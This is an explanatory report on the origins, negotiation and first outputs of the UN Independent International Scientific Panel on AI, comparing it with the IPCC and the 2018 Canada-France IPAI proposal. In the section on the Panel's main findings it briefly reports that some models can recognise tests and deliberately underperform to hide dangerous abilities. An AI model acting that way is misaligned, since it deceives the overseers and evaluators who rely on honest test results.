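# The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the 2018 proposal for an International Panel on AI

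## Where did the idea of a world scientific panel on AI come from?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess, for the United Nations, what artificial intelligence can do and how it is changing people's lives. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, and the United Nations describes it as the first global scientific body on AI. Once a year the Panel presents a report to a new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other parties discuss it. The report is meant to inform policy choices without recommending any.

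The idea dates from 2018, when Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). That proposal led to a different kind of body, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Interest in a scientific panel grew again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

### The climate panel as a model

The usual model for an AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, which the United States and other nations formed in 1988. The IPCC reviews the published literature on climate change and reports what it establishes and how firmly, but does no new research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that a recent assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading machine-learning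 conference borrow from the IPCC's methods, counts six full assessments in 37 years. Each goes through several rounds of outside review and comes with a short Summary for Policymakers.

Government representatives and scientists go through the summary of an IPCC report line by line until they agree on the wording, and any change has to stay consistent with the underlying scientific report. This gives every government a chance to soften a sentence, but it also makes the summary hard to disown afterwards. Governments that have endorsed a summary are not supposed to reopen its content in the UN climate negotiations, which gives it what *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, quoting an earlier study, calls a "perceived binding force". The IPCC also aims to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". It can report what a given amount of warming would do, but it leaves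 governments to decide how to respond.

The problem with copying the IPCC for AI is the IPCC's slow pace. It has completed six assessments in 37 years, or about one every six years. A panel that started work on that timetable when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would publish its first assessment in late 2028.

### What Canada and France proposed in 2018

On 7 June 2018, just before Canada hosted a G7 summit, Canada and France called for an "international study group" on AI, not yet using the word "panel". The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed a group of government experts and recognised experts from science, industry and civil society, supported by a small permanent structure. The group would analyse the scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence, and "must be able to work independently". A task force had until the end of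 the year to work out the group's scope and governance.

By December 2018 the study group had become the IPAI, and Canadian and French leaders announced its mandate at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal. WIRED's *Canada, France Plan Global Panel to Study the Effects of AI* opened with the founding of the IPCC, the international climate panel, and reported that the two governments would set up "a similar group" for AI, to rein in unethical uses and limit economic disruption such as job losses from automation.

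The mandate itself, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, describes something looser. The IPAI's mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". By that the two governments meant AI that puts people first, respects human rights and diversity, leaves nobody out, and still helps innovation and the economy along. It would be a multistakeholder body, meaning that scientists, companies, civil society groups, international organisations and governments would all take part. It would produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members", set up working groups, and keep track of AI work at the G7, the G20, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly rich countries, so as to find gaps and improve coordination. It would look at AI from six perspectives:

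- scientific and technological advances
- economic transformation
- respect for human rights
- the collective and society
- geopolitical developments
- cultural diversity

The December mandate lacks several features of the IPCC. It sets no timetable for regular assessments, and reports appear when members ask for them. It also has no procedure for governments to approve a summary. "Guiding" the adoption of AI is hard to reconcile with a rule against prescribing policy. The mandate omits the June statement's sentence about working independently, and neither text mentions the IPCC. The two governments clearly wanted a global point of reference on AI research (both texts use that phrase), but science is only one of the six perspectives, and the mandate gives as much space to convening and coordinating as to assessing evidence.

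### From panel to partnership

In May 2019 the two governments moved further in the same direction, releasing a draft declaration and an outline of the IPAI's structure. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) describes a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups on particular topics and a yearly conference of experts. Participants would commit to ten shared values, including a human-centric approach to AI, openness, and the protection of "democratic values, processes and institutions". That last commitment is an odd condition of entry for a body meant to establish facts for the whole world, since it would presumably have kept some governments out. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, and the launch was due that summer at the G7 summit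 in Biarritz.

The launch slipped by almost a year, in large part because of American reluctance. In January 2020, *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reported that the IPAI had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI and that the United States did not like the plan. The US government worried that the group would hamper AI development with rigid standards or regulations. The Trump administration dropped its opposition in May 2020. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, attributed the change to growing American unease about a world shaped by China's view of the technology, and said the White House now wanted to help steer AI towards democratic interests.

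GPAI started work in June 2020 with 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor any African country was among them. GPAI's stated aim was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy" through research and pilot projects. Four working groups did this work, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. A centre in Montreal supported the first two groups, and a centre in Paris supported the other two. A council that included government ministers headed GPAI, and the OECD ran the secretariat. Canada promised up to C$15 million over five years.

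The IPAI's working groups survived, but the standing assessment was never established. The timing makes it hard to attribute this entirely to US pressure. The May 2019 plan, which predated the change of name, already included the working groups, the steering committee and the yearly expert meeting, and the December 2018 mandate had made assessments depend on members' requests. Canada and France had put little of the comparison with the IPCC in writing from the start, and US pressure may well have ended what remained of it.

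GPAI still exists. It had grown to 29 members by the end of 2022. The OECD, which began by hosting its secretariat, now lists GPAI among its own programmes.

Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, co-chaired GPAI's working group on responsible AI in 2020. He is a Montreal computer scientist who helped pioneer deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Science|Business called him the group's "star recruit".

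### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT and its competitors prompted many proposals for international AI institutions, and the IPCC was only one of the models for them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, lists papers from 2020 to 2024 that drew on the IPCC, the body that sets aviation standards, the physics laboratory CERN, arms control agreements and financial standard-setters. Several authors wanted to combine features of more than one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals since 2023 for agreements to limit the risks of advanced AI, and finds that most aim to regulate AI models above some threshold of computing power. It lists building scientific consensus as one of five processes that would support such an agreement, along with standards, audits, verification and incentives.

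Ho and colleagues discussed the idea of a scientific panel most fully in 2023. The group of eleven included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, several political scientists, and Bengio. They outlined four possible institutions. The first, a "Commission on Frontier AI", was an intergovernmental body that would bring experts together to assess the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. It might study AI's uses for sustainable development, how regulation affects innovation, who benefits from AI, and capabilities with both civilian and military uses.

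Ho and colleagues argue that some dangers of advanced AI may call for international action before they materialise. In their view, governments are unlikely to act together in advance without some shared account of where the technology is heading, and a representative group of experts is a plausible way to get one. Experts disagree about advanced AI, even about whether it could cause human extinction. Other writers see the lack of agreement on AI's risks as an obstacle to building institutions, but Ho and colleagues see it as a reason to start with an expert panel.

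Ho and colleagues were not very confident that the commission would work. Climate scientists had a mature discipline to summarise, but there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, so the commission might have to develop some of the science itself by running workshops, publishing research agendas and writing a common conceptual framework. With less established science to rely on, it could also be more exposed to political pressure if states nominated its experts, as they do for the IPCC. Ho and colleagues concluded that a commission aiming at broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that less formal advisory panels with less political authority might be better suited to the pace of change.

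These are good objections, though the first has lost some force since 2023 because research on AI risk has grown a great deal. The worry about representation applies directly to the UN, which can hardly set up a panel that leaves regions out.

By 2024 there was also a working example with a narrower scope. After the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the British government commissioned an expert assessment, chaired by Bengio, of the risks of advanced AI. It later became the International AI Safety Report. The UN's own advisers had to decide, among other things, whether a UN panel should also focus on risks or cover the benefits too.

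### The Advisory Body's recommendation

Those advisers were the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from government, business, universities and civil society, and served in their personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024, after consultations that included 18 expert sessions and more than 250 written submissions. The report represents a majority consensus, so not every member endorses every point.

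The Advisory Body's terms of reference had mentioned detailed recommendations for "a new international agency" to govern AI, but the members decided against proposing one. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. The Advisory Body had also ranked the possible functions of international AI governance by how "hard" an institution each would need. The functions of a scientific panel, scanning the horizon and building scientific consensus, came out as the softest. A panel was the first recommendation partly because it would require so little of governments.

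There were also positive reasons for a panel. The field produces so much information that officials struggle to tell hype from reality, and the confusion favours the big AI companies over policymakers and the public. Those companies know far more about their systems than most governments do. Fundamental research has been moving into private firms, partly because computing power costs so much, and commercial interests may distort it. Countries that do little science together misunderstand one another. The Advisory Body thought a single global assessment would address these problems more cheaply than many overlapping ones.

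The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI compared seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including GPAI's 2022 ministerial declaration. Only the members of the G7, the group from which the IPAI had come, had joined all seven. 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of Africa's 54. A survey of 348 AI experts from 68 countries also found that perceptions of risk varied by region, which the Advisory Body took as a reason to include every region when describing the risks. Broad representation is probably the strongest argument for putting a panel at the UN rather than in a forum that could work faster. But the Advisory Body's report contains no answer to the concern Ho and colleagues had raised a year earlier, that such representation may make scientific agreement harder to reach.

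The recommendation was for an independent panel of experts from many disciplines, working as volunteers, with three products:

| Product | How often | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Main report | Every year | AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties; where scientists agree, and where research is lacking |
| Thematic research digests | Every quarter | Areas where AI could help to reach the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, its targets on poverty, health, climate and so on |
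| Ad hoc reports | As needed | Emerging issues, especially new risks or serious gaps in governance |

The panel would cover both the benefits and risks of AI, and on risks it could build on work by others, including the assessment that Britain had commissioned. The Advisory Body suggested 30 to 50 members, some nominated by states and others self-nominated, for an initial three to five years, with perhaps two plenary meetings a year in person. A steering committee would draw up the research agenda. The panel's findings would be independent, and it would not necessarily do its own research. Late in the report, in the passage on a possible agency, the Advisory Body added that the panel could commission research on the warning signs that would justify creating one, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain.

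The Advisory Body took inspiration from the IPCC but did not use it as a template. It credited the IPCC with building the shared understanding that pushed climate negotiations towards concrete results, and listed it with the UN committee on atomic radiation, the international biodiversity panel and the scientific committee on Antarctic research. It said that none of these was "perfectly suited to assessing AI technology" and that none should be copied directly. The proposal calls for a yearly report and quarterly digests, whereas the IPCC has produced six assessments in 37 years. It also does not include line-by-line approval by governments.

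The six other recommendations were a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance, an exchange for AI standards, a network for building AI skills and capacity, a global fund for AI, a framework for AI training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The report mentions GPAI several times, always as an existing initiative or a partner. The panel should "partner with and build on" research by the OECD and GPAI, and GPAI's two centres of expertise could support the capacity network. The report never mentions the IPAI and contains no evidence that its members had the 2018 plan in mind. Its timeline of international AI initiatives begins in 2019, a year after the Canadian and French proposal, and its precedents for a scientific panel all come from outside AI.

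Member states took up the idea the same month, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. In this agreement on digital technology, they committed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. According to the United Nations, the Panel was "to advance scientific understanding" and make sure that international deliberations draw on the best available evidence. Governments took almost another year to negotiate the detailed terms.

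## What did the General Assembly create in 2025, and how does it differ from earlier models?

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Panel and the Global Dialogue. The four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is precise about who sits on the Panel and when the Dialogue meets, but contains much less detail on how the Panel should do its work.

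### The Panel's terms

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. They synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Their yearly summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", like the IPCC's reports, and they may add thematic briefs when they see a need. This is a lighter programme than the Advisory Body had suggested, which included quarterly research digests.

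The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". Governments can comment freely at these briefings, but no clause lets them change a report.

The UN Secretary-General must publish selection criteria, open a call for candidates and recommend 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. The criteria are expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance between regions and between men and women. The list should also draw on countries at different levels of technological development, and the Secretary-General gives "due consideration" to governments' nominees. UN employees cannot serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

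Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, objected that this cap could exclude excellent candidates, especially people with two nationalities, while powerful states could still quietly influence appointments. Excluding them is a real drawback because a few countries employ a large share of the world's AI researchers. But without a cap, those countries could fill much of the Panel, and broad representation was the main reason for putting it at the UN.

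Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. Disclosing an interest does not disqualify anyone, and the resolution has no rule on which interests are too large or who decides.

Military AI is outside the scope of both the Panel and the Dialogue. This exclusion clearly rules out a study of autonomous weapons, but it is harder to apply to a system that finds flaws in software, because both a bank and an army could use it.

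### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is open to companies, researchers and civil society groups as well as governments. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, always alongside an existing UN event. After a launch meeting in New York in September 2025, the first full session was in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. The second is due in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development.

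Each session has a plenary open to all participants, with a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Panel's report, and discussions by theme. The resolution lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to build and use AI
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- whether different countries' rules can work together
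- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write their own summary afterwards, so governments do not have to negotiate its wording.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue have the extra task of holding consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The resolution does not specify their form, so they could be a substantial text or a few general sentences.

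The Dialogue may matter more than the Panel for the many countries outside earlier AI initiatives. Mishra and Manger (2025) point out in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that the Dialogue gives these countries an equal place. Manger handles UN negotiations on AI for the German foreign ministry but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

### Money and the 2027 review

The Secretary-General must support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates". In UN usage, this means that the Assembly grants no new money and staff have to come from existing offices. The resolution encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, for example by paying the travel costs of participants from developing countries. These contributions have to be public.

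This was a difficult time to rely on existing resources. Mishra and Manger describe cuts to the UN workforce and plans to move staff to cheaper cities. They expected the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to be central to running both bodies, but say it had only a handful of secure posts and depended heavily on voluntary funding. They wanted clear criteria for vetting donors, so that technology companies could not use donations to gain political influence. The resolution contains no such criteria, and an AI company may help fund the body that assesses its products as long as the payment is made public.

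Under the resolution's last paragraph, the Assembly "may" use its review of the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, to consider and decide whether both bodies' terms of reference continue. The resolution sets no expiry date, and the United Nations' *FAQ* calls the Panel a "standing" mechanism. But the resolution leaves unclear what happens if the Assembly decides nothing, and it does not specify whether members can serve a second term.

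The review will fall within the first members' term, which runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. If governments hold it in late 2027, they will have one preliminary report and one full annual report to judge by. They will also be deciding the future of a body whose recent findings some of them may dislike. In this respect, the Panel is less independent of governments than its membership rules suggest.

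### What governments bargained over

Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain led the talks. The first consultation was on 17 January 2025. On 28 February they circulated a summary of what they had heard, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It described a panel that would do horizon scanning, give early warnings and start its own "targeted research" on gaps in capacity, with a selection committee to oversee the choice of experts. The founding resolution contains none of this and provides only for a synthesis of existing research, though the UN's FAQ still calls the Panel an "early-warning system".

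The first full draft of the resolution, on 19 March, proposed a Panel with two tiers. According to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, the Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20 to oversee all the Panel's work, and the General Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to it.

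The next draft, on 15 May, gave governments more influence. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and provide input. A 20-member appointment committee would choose the Panel's members. The Plenary would elect half of the committee from governments' nominees, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half.

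Both bodies disappeared on 4 June in revision 2, which Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) presented as containing "bridging proposals" for the areas where governments disagreed. This draft introduced the Secretary-General's list. It also added the word "non-prescriptive", as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes. The main structure then stayed the same, but the details kept moving until August:

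| | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 (24 June) | Revision 4 (17 July) | Final text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | "Encourages" it | Requires it | Requires it | Requires it |
| Cap on members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Governments' nominations | "Due consideration" | "Due consideration" | No mention | "Due consideration" |
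| Briefings to the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Next step on AI governance | A chapter in the Compact review | A separate resolution | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| Future of both bodies | Assembly "shall" review them | Assembly "may" decide on continuation | Assembly "may" decide on continuation | Assembly "may" decide on continuation |

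The rules on members' independence became stricter over successive drafts. The June version (revision 2) of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* would have allowed a candidate to keep a financial interest private, and five or ten members to come from one country. The third revision required candidates to disclose financial interests, limited the number of members from one country, and barred UN staff. The fourth revision replaced the nationality limit with a cap by affiliation, and the final text included both caps.

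The exclusion of military AI also became stricter. In revision 2, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the scope of the Global Digital Compact, but by revision 4 it limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published during the talks by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, warned that the exclusion could leave out many systems with both civilian and military uses.

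The text on the Dialogue's outcome became weaker, replacing a declaration with consultations on common understandings, which commit governments to much less. Governments would have negotiated a declaration line by line, and revision 4 would also have let other parties endorse it.

The drafts do not show which government asked for which change, but *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) describes the main positions. Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote it after representing a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. By Oweke's account, these countries wanted a bigger part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel guidance on administration and governance. The Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Almost everyone agreed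 that the Panel needed protection from big technology companies. Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance, because they compete for mandates and money.

The bloc's own statement fits this account. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Group of 77 (2025) and China said they had pressed for "meaningful participation in nomination processes", a clear outcome for the Dialogue and a strong intergovernmental framework. Their first priority was help building capacity. The European Union's speaker stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the role of non-governmental participants in the Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iran went furthest, wanting the selection of experts to remain "firmly under the authority of Member States", as Rahimi-Midani reports.

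Oweke's description of the link as "tenuous" reflects a negotiator's view. The Plenary proposed in the May draft would have been a fairly strong link, with power over half of the appointment committee. Developing countries got nothing like it, but they did get longer passages on capacity, including computing power and skills, and the return of "due consideration" for governments' nominees, which revision 4 had dropped. The Global North got most of what it wanted on control of the Panel itself.

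Global Partners Digital had a different objection to revision 2. It considered the new appointment process "more state-centric" because the draft removed the independent committee. That was a fair complaint about the committee, but the same draft also abolished the governments' Plenary. Civil society had little chance to argue its case. Rahimi-Midani counts two invitations to outside parties in eight months, for a couple of hours each, and the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* also lists two such sessions, on 18 February and 2 April.

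On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put what they called the final draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text is accepted unless a government objects by a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. A government presumably objected, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) came with a fifth revision, dated 1 August.

### The Panel beside the IPAI and the IPCC

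The 2018 mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published left most questions of design open, which makes the comparison with the IPAI rather one-sided:

| | IPAI (2018 mandate) | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Scientists, companies, civil society, international organisations and governments | Governments, with scientists as authors | 40 experts in a personal capacity |
| Who picks the experts | No provision | Governments and organisations nominate; a bureau of experts selects | The Secretary-General proposes; the General Assembly appoints |
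| Who approves the text | No provision | Governments approve the summary line by line | The Panel's members |
| How often it reports | When members ask | Every six or seven years | Every year, with briefs in between |
| Who sets the rules of procedure | No provision | All member governments, in plenary | No provision; in practice, the Panel |

Governments help define the IPCC's questions, and they approve its summary. For the UN Panel, governments appoint the members and discuss the findings after publication, but have no formal role in between. According to the UN's FAQ, the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

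The founding resolution's largest gap is probably its lack of rules of procedure. Mishra and Manger praised the resolution as unusually detailed, while Oweke calls it vague and blames governments that could not agree on fuller principles and settled for what they could pass. Each description fits part of the text. The resolution specifies the number of vice-chairs and where the Dialogue meets, but not what counts as evidence, who reviews drafts, whether members vote, or how reports should treat dissent. In the IPCC, a plenary of governments settles such matters. Oweke expected that the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs would have to write the rules and apply them.

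The Panel has started to work out its own procedures. In the UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), co-chair Bengio describes what the members had arranged by June. They split into seven working groups by topic, and every member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions. At a meeting in Madrid in April, the members discussed what to do if one of them rejected a conclusion outright. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and decide whether to sign off, and that the report would state any disagreement at the end. No member can veto the majority's view, and none recorded a dissent in the first report.

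This resembles IPCC practice, since IPCC reports can also carry dissenting comments, but the IPCC has many more formal procedures. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* describes a standard vocabulary, tied to numerical ranges of likelihood, that IPCC authors use to express how uncertain a finding is when they cannot agree. The founding resolution does not require the Panel to use such a vocabulary or to seek outside review. In June 2026, Bengio was still saying that the Panel might set up a mechanism for consulting experts and others outside it.

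Because governments do not approve the Panel's text, none can hold up a report or insist on a softer sentence. The Panel also avoids an approval process that, as Oweke notes, has become harder at the IPCC as climate change has become more political. Some pressure towards caution remains. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, told the Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that governments should read the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

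The drawback is that governments do not approve the wording of the Panel's reports, so any of them can ignore a report without contradicting itself. Governments also have no formal way to tell the Panel in advance what they need to know. At the June briefing, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's role and would quickly politicise it. India's delegate wanted strict adherence to the mandate and as much attention to AI's benefits for developing countries as to its risks. In an IPCC-style plenary, governments would have had these arguments before the scientists started writing.

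Annual reports come out sooner but leave less time for checking. The IPCC's cycle is too slow for AI, but it leaves time for outside review, and the IPCC has many authors to share the work. The Panel has 40 people to cover all of AI every year. The Assembly appointed its first members in February 2026, and they had to deliver by July. Ressa said they had "roughly a month to argue this all out". They called the result preliminary and postponed the first full annual report until 2027.

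Even a yearly report may come too late for some purposes. The EU's delegate observed that AI capabilities change too fast for annual reporting, and asked what the Panel could offer between reports. Bengio described a further delay that more frequent reporting would not remove, because studies of AI's effects take months or years to carry out and publish, and companies release the technology without waiting for them. Since the Panel may only synthesise existing research, it will often find little to work with on the newest systems. Its quickest option is to publish thematic briefs, for which the EU proposed nine subjects, ranging from AI and children to cybersecurity. But the briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, according to Oweke, so the Panel's work on the newest developments may well be its least thoroughly checked.

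## What has the Panel published, and what does it say?

Between July and September 2026, the Panel published a Preliminary Report on AI as a whole and a thematic brief on a single security incident. Governments with very different views of AI welcomed the report. The brief drew public criticism about two weeks after it appeared, mostly for blaming the technology more than the company behind it.

### How the members wrote the Preliminary Report

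The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its Preliminary Report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The members had about three months to prepare it. They met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. Ressa told the Dialogue that the writing had taken about six weeks, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The members left wide consultation with outsiders for later.

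According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. The disclaimer also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

Discrepancies between the executive summary and the body of the report also suggest haste. The summary says automated chemistry labs have made materials discovery more than ten times faster. The body claims only a tenfold increase in data throughput, and a lab can produce ten times as much data without finding new materials ten times as fast. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body, the figure is roughly 60%, applies only to the United States and starts from 1940.

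These slips don't affect the main findings, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught them. They matter more in the summary than they would elsewhere. The download page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report* offers the summary in the UN's six official languages but the full text only in English and French, so many officials will have read only the summary.

### The main findings

The Panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Governments therefore face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make important decisions about AI, but it may come too late for those decisions to help.

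The report measures growth in AI capabilities mainly with benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel also cites a study of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision. The study found that the length of the software tasks agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

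A few countries and companies control most of this technology. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13. Private firms made 91% of all these models. A few companies therefore make most of the decisions about safeguards and release, and most governments depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

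Those companies also largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess, and concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Even an honest company could misjudge its own model, because some models can recognise when they are being tested and could then hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose.

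Laws, standards and voluntary codes might make up for some of this, but few people have checked whether they work. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, most of them at the level of individual companies. Some have no way of measuring results, and others measure only inputs. The evidence about these instruments is therefore weak, but it doesn't show that they fail.

The report discusses the benefits of AI at length, and its best examples come from systems built for one purpose. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands of them because a network of clinics was already there to treat the people it identified.

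An experiment in Türkiye supports a similar point about education. Researchers randomly gave nearly a thousand secondary school students an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints and step-by-step guidance, or no AI. In practice sessions, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the tutor did 127% better. When the researchers later tested what the students had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse, but the tutoring version reduced this harm.

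### What the Panel could not conclude

The Panel lists subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- whether faster work on particular tasks will add up to growth across the economy
- how AI will change the labour market
- how much AI raises the risk that a non-state group will deliberately cause a pandemic
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its full life cycle
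- the full effects of the supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether governance instruments work in practice
- how people's individual use of AI adds up to effects on society

The evidence on jobs shows why the Panel was cautious. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that institutions shape AI's effect on jobs, which is plausible, but two studies of different groups cannot establish it.

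Most economic research on AI also comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. The Panel warns that policies based on this research may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Its broad membership does little to solve this, because a member from Burkina Faso or Uganda can point out that data are missing, but the Panel cannot collect them.

### How quickly the figures aged

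The Preliminary Report gives the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, as 88%, up from 19% in January 2025. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, halving the remaining gap to a perfect score, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The Panel warns that once models score almost perfectly on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

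The financial figures went out of date even faster. The report puts the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies at about $73 billion, including $72 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI. Todd's figure for those two companies was $100 billion by July, the month the report came out.

A yearly report cannot keep such numbers current, and the Panel promises to update the text during the year. Governments would do better to rely on the Panel's findings about who controls computing power and who designs the safety tests than on any particular score. Those findings should stay accurate longer, because the arrangements they describe take years to change.

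### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition appeared in February, five months before the Panel's report. The two differ most clearly in their mandates. Britain originally commissioned the Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The Panel is much smaller, but the General Assembly appointed its members and has to receive its work.

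The Safety Report concentrates on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and agents, and on ways to manage those risks. General-purpose AI is the Panel's main topic too, but the Panel also looks at crop forecasts, classroom teaching, medical screening and human rights. The Panel discusses language at length. More than 7,000 languages are in use, and AI works well in only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about a patient's treatment.

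The Panel's report and the Safety Report overlap a great deal on risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among policy experts who noticed that both cover labour market disruption, biological threats, individual autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. Both reports also find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. The Panel cites the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma, developers' goodwill and the weakness of governance instruments.

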